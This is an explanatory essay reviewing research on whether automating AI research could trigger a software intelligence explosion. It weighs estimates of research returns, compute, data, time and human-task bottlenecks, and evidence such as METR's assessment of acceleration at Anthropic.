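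Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research input by counting the different authors who had published in a field. Their estimates were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three fields they studied. Only the third lies entirely above 1, the threshold below which the loop fades. Tadepalli's more recent estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is just above that threshold.

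The last column of this table shows what each value would mean for a fully automated loop with fixed hardware and no duplicated effort.

| Estimate | Data | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Central value for a model of AI software | 1.2 | 0.89 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.87 times |
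| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 0.72 times |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | 1 to 4 | 1 to 0.59 times |

These estimates are less independent than they look in the table. Davidson worked on two of them, Ho worked on both the chess study and the one with Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson also co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues. A few people made many of the same choices about how to measure progress and research, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

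### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly AI progress would accelerate after full automation if the estimates from Ho and Whitfill are right.

1. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ (the effect of adding researchers) of 1.40 and a β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) of 1.01. This makes r about 1.39.
2. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast. The next doubling then takes 76% as long.
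3. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Software would be several hundred times as efficient as at the start.

This calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress and leaves out any immediate speedup when AI takes over the research. Forethought's median guess for that speedup is eightfold.

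The λ of 1.40 is a much less cautious estimate. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Researchers might help one another that much, but the high value could also mean that author counts leave out something, such as the extra computing power those authors had each year.

If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. So the headline figure of 17 months also depends on λ, which people debating r tend to ignore.

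The calculation also uses the smooth growth equation, which becomes less realistic as growth speeds up. By the end, a doubling takes only about 16 days, while a large training run can now last three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, but say it is unclear how far this can go. Their result assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress, so it is better read as what r alone would allow than as a forecast.

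### Why the estimates could be wrong

Counting researchers is a poor way to measure research. If Ho and Whitfill define a field too narrowly, they leave out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it uses, and if they define it too broadly, they include people who contributed nothing. Since r depends only on growth rates, this wouldn't matter if all these groups grew at the same rate, but there is no reason to expect them to. Counting authors also gives a first-year student the same weight as a leading researcher.

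A bigger problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments and train larger models, so counting only the researchers overstates how much they contributed to progress. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AIs doing research would soar while the number of chips stayed the same. An r measured while researchers and chips were both increasing is therefore probably too high.

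*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to worry about this. Earlier work had estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations of those years on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature brought the total to under 100-fold.

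Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, from slight for small models to enormous for very large ones. So part of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was one discovery whose benefit grew each year as companies bought more chips.

A company that stopped buying chips would lose the part of its yearly progress that came from increasing its computing power. It would keep the gains it had already made, and its progress wouldn't slow to the rate seen in small models. Researchers might discover another design like the transformer, but if they could test it only on small models, they might not notice how good it was.

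Another problem with these studies is that they measure the cost of training a model, while the loop depends on the cost of running one, which limits how many AI researchers a company can employ. Chan and colleagues cite research in which the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even a 9-fold fall would give an r of 2 if research input tripled each year. But some of the fall came from cheaper hardware, and nobody has a good estimate of r for running costs alone.

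The estimates of r might also be too low because most of them ignore improvements made after pretraining, including better scaffolds. A smarter AI might also be worth more than any number of ordinary ones, so gains in ability could expand the research workforce by more than the estimates reflect.

Whatever r is now, it has to fall eventually. Suppose it falls steadily, as in Forethought's model, and reaches zero at a limit 40 doublings away. If the loop starts with the values that Chan and colleagues used, r drops to 1 after about 11 doublings, and progress peaks at around five times today's pace, short of the tenfold speed-up. A more distant limit would allow the tenfold speed-up, but nobody knows where the limit is.

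The equations themselves might also fail, because economists have checked them mainly against growth of a few percent a year, hundreds of times slower than the growth in these scenarios.

Better data wouldn't be hard to collect. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and see how much each achieves. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Managers might guess badly, but their guesses would at least separate the effect of researchers from that of chips, which the historical data can't do.

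### Naam's missing factor of five to ten

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, is usually optimistic about technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology.

Naam argued in September that AI can already do some narrow tasks better than any person, but that real research is much messier than the benchmarks that measure those tasks. Naam also argued that progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. Some of AI's help to researchers may therefore maintain the pace rather than raise it.

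For example, if r is 1, a company has to triple its research input every year to keep tripling efficiency. If hiring and chip purchases slow down and supply only a 1.5-fold increase, AI has to double research productivity every year just to maintain that pace. AI could then be enormously useful to researchers without visibly accelerating progress.

Naam's finding that the loop is five to ten times too weak and an r above 1 can both hold, because Naam's figure is about the current loop, in which people still do much of the work. The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the whole workforce.

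Naam illustrates the loop's strength with the model from Wu and colleagues, whose own numbers help explain the difference. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They find that, with a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

They then estimate the actual benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The loop would need to be a little less than twice as strong.

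But Wu and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and they add that labour is only part of research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If engineers are four times as productive but labour counts for a third of research input, total input rises by a factof the cube root of four, or about 1.6. The next table applies this to their model.

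| Assumption | Extra research from one doubling of software efficiency | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes people 4 times as productive, and labour is all that matters | 48% | 1.8 times |
| AI makes people 4 times as productive, and labour is a third of research input | 14% | 5 times |
| AI makes people twice as productive, and labour is a third of research input | 7% | 11 times |
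| AI does all the research, and labour is all that matters | 100% | Already strong enough |

The second and third rows give almost exactly Naam's range. Twofold isn't especially pessimistic, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold. So a loop can be five to ten times too weak today and still become self-sustaining after full automation, if r is high enough and chips don't limit research.

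The assumption about labour matters as much for the future as for today. If labour counted for only a third of research input and the number of chips stayed the same, even a fully automated loop would need an r above 3, rather than 1, by the measure that includes all inputs.

Naam followed up in November with evidence that AI is less useful in real research than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with data from inside AI companies. The forecasts put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times what OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times what Google had measured on its own. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who extends a benchmark trend to predict when AI will do research alone. It is weaker evidence about the loop's current strength, because AI can save a researcher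 a lot of time without finishing long tasks by itself.

Another part of Naam's case, his claim in September that he saw no sign of AI progress accelerating, now looks weaker. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that METR has since found a speed-up at Anthropic and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. Outsiders can't fully check this because METR relied partly on non-public data.

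Progress also speeds up when companies spend more, so faster progress doesn't by itself mean that r is above 1. Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, though, as with chips, that alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

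The gap may close even if Wu's numbers are right, because each extra point seems to help researchers more than the last. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Lambert's lossy loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert expects a year or more of rapid progress, partly because coding assistants have made it much easier to build complicated AI systems. But he doubts that models can then keep accelerating progress on their own, because adding more agents creates waste.

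In the equations, this is a claim about λ. Suppose β is 0.7. If AI agents never duplicate one another's work, λ is 1 and r is about 1.4, so the loop accelerates. If λ falls to 0.7, r is exactly 1, and doubling the number of agents makes progress only 62% faster. With any more duplication, the loop fades, even though every agent still contributes something.

Lambert's argument therefore holds only if the waste is fairly bad. It could be, because thousands of copies of one model share the same habits and blind spots, so they may well try the same things. Human researchers have different training and stubborn disagreements, which waste some effort but also send people in different directions.

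Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could answer that human researchers waste effort too. Rival companies repeat one another's secret experiments, and most failures go unpublished. AI agents could share every result with one another within seconds. A developer can also use its efficiency gains to run fewer, better AI researchers instead of more copies, which would avoid some of the duplication. These points don't establish what λ would be for a million AI agents, and neither do the historical estimates, because they are based on human researchers.

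Lambert's scepticism also rests on how AI has improved so far. In an earlier essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he called research on data the foundation of progress in algorithms. He also saw no sign that language models would become far better than people in a narrow field, as AlphaGo did. This now looks wrong for at least mathematics. Smith quotes Patel on how AI went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

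Patel thinks AI will succeed in AI research the way it has in mathematics. He argues that AI did so well in mathematics because it was extremely persistent and connected ideas from neighbouring fields, which let it find many easy results that people had missed. If AI research has a similar supply of overlooked results, estimates of r based on human researchers will underestimate what AI can find at first.

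Those results could run out quickly, though. Wu and colleagues mention a model that compares AI research to picking apples. As Tadepalli explains, AI can reach only the apples below a certain height. It picks those quickly, and then a better AI system is needed to reach higher ones. The sudden run of results in mathematics fits this model, but it would also fit the start of an accelerating loop. The two would look different only later, depending on whether each new AI system made enough new discoveries to build a better one sooner.

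## What could hold the loop back: computing power, data, time or tasks only people can do?

If r is above 1, AI researchers multiply faster than new ideas get harder to find. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, data to train new models, time for training to finish, and perhaps people to do what AI can't. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole research process no matter how fast the rest becomes.

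Chan and colleagues reviewed these frictions and concluded that a software-driven intelligence explosion could plausibly overcome them. But they found mixed evidence on computing power and no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would matter.

### Computing power

AI companies use research chips to train their final models, to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Wu and colleagues, cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run at most a thousandth as many experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

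Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company responds by raising its ratio of chips to researchers by 2%, σ is 2. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1. When σ is 0, they are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

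The table shows how much research effort rises if a company adds AI labour but no chips, assuming that labour and chips matter equally at the start.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. As the loop nears that ceiling, extra AI labour stops helping, while ideas keep getting harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the loop could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed team of people would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates under the usual condition that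 r is above 1.

The limit might still be far off. With a σ of 0.8, research effort could rise 16-fold before a lack of chips prevented any further increase. The research organisation Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, says the potential reach of a software loop depends on how strongly experiments and ideas complement each other, and that it knows of no good estimate.

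Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research. Computing became far cheaper relative to staff over this period, so they could see how strongly companies shifted towards it.

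Their first model treats computing power as the input that researchers need. It gives a σ of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop.

The second model instead counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. If that run becomes ten times as large, each of these experiments needs ten times as much computing power, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would mean that adding researchers achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

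The answer flips because AI models grew faster than chips got cheaper. A unit of computing power became cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In both models of AI research, companies shifted spending from staff to computing. If computing had become cheaper, they were probably substituting it for staff, but if it had become more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

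Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the result, and doing so changes it completely. The first result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

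The second model depends on their weakest figure, the ratio of research computing to training computing. They had no yearly data on research computing, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They admit that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the real ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that puts computing for experiments at nine times that for final training runs, instead of a third.

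The study doesn't establish whether chips would stop the loop, but it finds that the answer depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this would raise the limit that computing power sets on progress, but wouldn't remove it. If AI researchers kept finding ways to learn more from smaller experiments, however, the limit would keep rising. Chan and colleagues point out that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Relying on this too much would be risky, because the transformer's advantage barely showed in small models.

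### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people had already written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers also train models on demonstrations by human experts, but people may struggle to demonstrate good work to a system that is better at the job than they are.

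In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning offers a way around the shortage, because the model learns from its own attempts after a proof checker or software tests have marked them. More practice requires only more computing power. This works well wherever the check is fast, cheap and hard to fool. In biology, a check may take weeks in a laboratory, and the result could still be due to chance.

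AI research is closer to programming than to biology in how quickly it gives feedback. An agent can change a training method, train a small model with it and see whether the model improved. But testing the change on the largest models takes far more time and computing power, so the data problem depends partly on how well small experiments predict results at that scale.

Better algorithms can also learn more from the same amount of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has had this effect, which would make a data shortage less serious.

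A lack of data outside programming and mathematics might not stop the loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whether algorithmic progress accelerates depends only on the narrow abilities AI needs to improve algorithms, not on the broad abilities that affect the economy. A company could therefore have AI that improved its own training faster and faster but remained mediocre at running a clinical trial. People outside the company might notice much less of such an intelligence explosion than the company's internal figures would show.

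### Time

If every improvement had to wait for a new training run of three months or more, the loop could run at most about four times a year, however many AI researchers the company had. Ord expects a minimum generation time like this to rule out a true singularity, and it could slow progress long before anything approached infinity.

Besides improving an existing model after pretraining, developers could make training more efficient. Each doubling of efficiency lets a company train an equally good model on the same chips in half the time, so five doublings would cut a three-month run to about three days. But if the company used the whole gain to train a more capable model, the run would still take three months.

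Apart from the time training runs take, progress could be delayed because some research steps have to happen one after another. In the standard research equations, adding researchers always speeds up progress, even if they duplicate a lot of work. If λ is 0.5, for instance, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes even if it hired as many of today's engineers as it liked, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

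AI research has similar sequences. Many steps in a training run need the result of an earlier step, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily finish any one run sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the equations. Useful research is limited by either the supply of researchers and equipment or the ability to use them all at once, whichever is scarcer. He calls this ability "parallelization technology" and gives software that coordinates teams of AI agents as an example.

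If the loop would explode without this limit, the outcome depends on how quickly that technology improves.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | What happens to the loop |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research workforce grows | It explodes as the standard equations predict |
| Slower than the workforce, but faster than the technology being researched | It explodes more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

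Trammell still thinks automation will probably bring a technological explosion. He expects a large one-off jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, because copies of an AI can share what they know easily. Hardly anyone has studied where the limit would be after that. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

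### Tasks only people can do

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in a research project instantly, but people still have to do the other half. If every task is essential, the project can go only about twice as fast. As AI speeds up its share of the work, the tasks left to people take up a growing share of the project's total time. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

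In Tadepalli's model, capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers, is efficiency multiplied by the fixed number of chips. The company assigns its people and chips to the tasks that make the best use of them.

In this model, σ measures how well plenty of one kind of task makes up for a shortage of another. Nobody has estimated it for AI research, so Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of the wider economy. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed:

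L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, which is also the output they would produce without AI. When σ is 0, the formula reduces to L/(1 − α). If AI can do half the tasks, all the researchers move to the other half, which then has twice as many people, so output doubles. When σ is 0.61, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others, so the ceiling is higher. With half the tasks automated, it is 2^2.56 times the output without AI, or about 6 times.

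The table gives research output as a multiple of what people would produce alone. All but the last column use a σ of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 9 times the human staff | AI labour worth 90 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour | Unlimited AI labour, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.4 | About 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 64 | About 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 91 | About 134,000 | 100 |

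If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output from 4.2 to only 5.4. Making the AI more efficient then adds almost nothing, because the tasks left to people limit output. If AI labour is worth nine times the human staff, output cannot exceed 10, because AI and people together supply only ten times the labour of the staff alone. Once output reaches that limit, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because it only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

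This is why Tadepalli gives each kind of improvement its own version of r. Efficiency returns are how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are how many times the ceiling doubles. Both have to be above 1, but AI never has to take over every task.

To estimate capability returns, he needed to know how quickly the work that only people can do is shrinking. There is no public list of all the tasks in AI research, so he used METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He combined this with how long people took on METR's test tasks, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On his fitted curve, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work left to people. He separates out the 46% of the horizon's growth that he credits to better software, because a software-driven explosion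 wouldn't get the help that came from more computing power.

By this calculation, doubling cumulative research shrinks the human-only share of the work by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about 11-fold. That is a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold. The efficiency return is only 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed.

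On these figures, tasks only people can do are not the most likely thing to stop the loop. Even if every task is essential, with a σ of 0, the capability return falls to about 1.35, which is still above the efficiency return. But a drop of 6% or 7% in the efficiency return would end the acceleration.

These inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the range of published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability didn't, and in the remaining 7% neither did. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too noisy and old to support a precise probability.

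The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability figure of 3.45 is uncertain. The curve that relates task length to automation depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. When Tadepalli fitted the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automated only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would then be about 1.4. If σ is also 0, the return drops to about 0.5, and human work does stall the loop. METR's tasks are also tidier than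 most research, with clear goals and automatic scoring.

The model leaves out some things that could change the result in either direction. It has no limit on computing power for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, which may understate how much such an AI could achieve. And it can't describe what happens if AI research becomes fully automated.

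Partial automation may also produce a burst of progress that soon runs out, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". This can happen when AI speeds up only one part of training, as AlphaEvolve did with a kernel used to train Gemini, or when it improves something already close to its limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### What AI researchers expect to be limiting

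Field and colleagues carried out 25 interviews in 2025 and published them in March 2026. Computing power was the most common worry, coming up as a limit in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Some researchers thought companies could deal with the shortage of computing power by building more, and others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth. One researcher at a leading AI company thought data would ultimately limit how far self-improvement could go.

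Fifteen of the researchers separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part to automate. Two thought the difficulty was recognising which ideas are good, since AI can easily produce many. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. A researcher at a leading company expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could judge their own answers well enough.

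This is a problem for Tadepalli's method, which is based on task length. Choosing the next experiment may take an expert only a few minutes, so the method would place it among the first tasks AI could do, even though it might be among the last.

Some evidence suggests that AI can learn to make these choices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is much easier than coming up with an idea as important as the transformer, but much of everyday research consists of such choices. The interviews are also more than a year old, and AI has become much better at research since then.

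Chan, Padarath and their co-authors suggest that companies track how researchers spend their time and how they divide computing power between different uses. These records could help companies learn what is holding the loop back. If staff spent more and more of their hours on a few kinds of decision while AI did everything else, those decisions would probably be the bottleneck.

### When hardware joins the loop

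A shortage of chips is most serious if the explosion has to happen within a year or so. Over a longer period, AI could help to design better chips, and the money it earned could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback loops between several areas of research, in which better software speeds up research on hardware and vice versa. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

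So loops too weak to accelerate progress alone might do so together. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to show that progress accelerates when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and would fade by itself. If better AI also brings in money for chips and data, and this adds 0.25, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates.

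In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and adding only 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth, as with other smooth equations, but growth could still be extremely fast before reaching that limit. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads quickly enough. Chan and colleagues note that we have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so nobody knows whether automation will spread that quickly.

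Companies can relieve the shortage of computing power only as fast as they can build more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. AI companies also fund most of their spending with investors' money instead of revenue, so if investors lost confidence, the companies could have to slow their chip purchases even while their models were still improving.

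## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at the companies that build the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI does a growing share of their research. An outside team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the gain. Whether the speed-up can sustain itself is much less clear, because the companies keep buying chips and some of the acceleration may have other causes.

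### What AI does inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents finish, without help, research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

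Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, handing over the task saves about 11 minutes on average. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes. The real savings are hard to work out, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may try harder ones as the agents improve.

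Staff at Anthropic report larger benefits. In March, their median estimate was that AI made them four times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites more recent informal reports from people using unreleased models that AI made them about twelve times as productive.

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to be wary of these estimates. METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, and by February METR (2026) thought it was probably saving programmers time. But METR had trouble measuring the gain, partly because lower pay affected who took part, and partly because it's hard to time people who are running several agents at once.

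Company surveys also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Counting code avoids relying on how productive people feel. But Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per day doesn't measure the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

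In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much extra research the code might represent. (He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.) His simplest formula is:

U = M^s

M is the increase in code, s is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in their total output. If they spent half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

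The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. The estimated rise in output hardly changes if code is a much worse or much better substitute. If extra code is nearly useless without more thinking, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become perhaps 23 times as fast. They would then have far more time to think, and their output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute for other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so coding would need to be only about four times as fast for them to write eight times as much. Their output would then rise about threefold.

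The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and it may help less with important code than with minor tools. The table shows how Kwa's adjustments change the estimate. The last column holds computing power constant and uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

| Assumption | Increase in each researcher's output | Increase in the pace of software progress |
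|---|---|---|
| All code is equally useful | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI helps less with important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| AI helps less with important code and also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| All code is equally useful, and AI also speeds up other work by 30% | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

Kwa's central guess is that researchers produce about 2.5 times as much. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so he doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase.

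Some of the code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before, and this problem is harder to rule out. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies in a project and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. People may also write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's estimate assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, an assumption he calls "somewhat dubious".

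### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

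The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

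METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and its reasons for giving AI so much of the credit. Seeing it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

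The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) admits that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. METR's data can therefore be consistent with a one-off gain combined with a somewhat smaller lasting acceleration.

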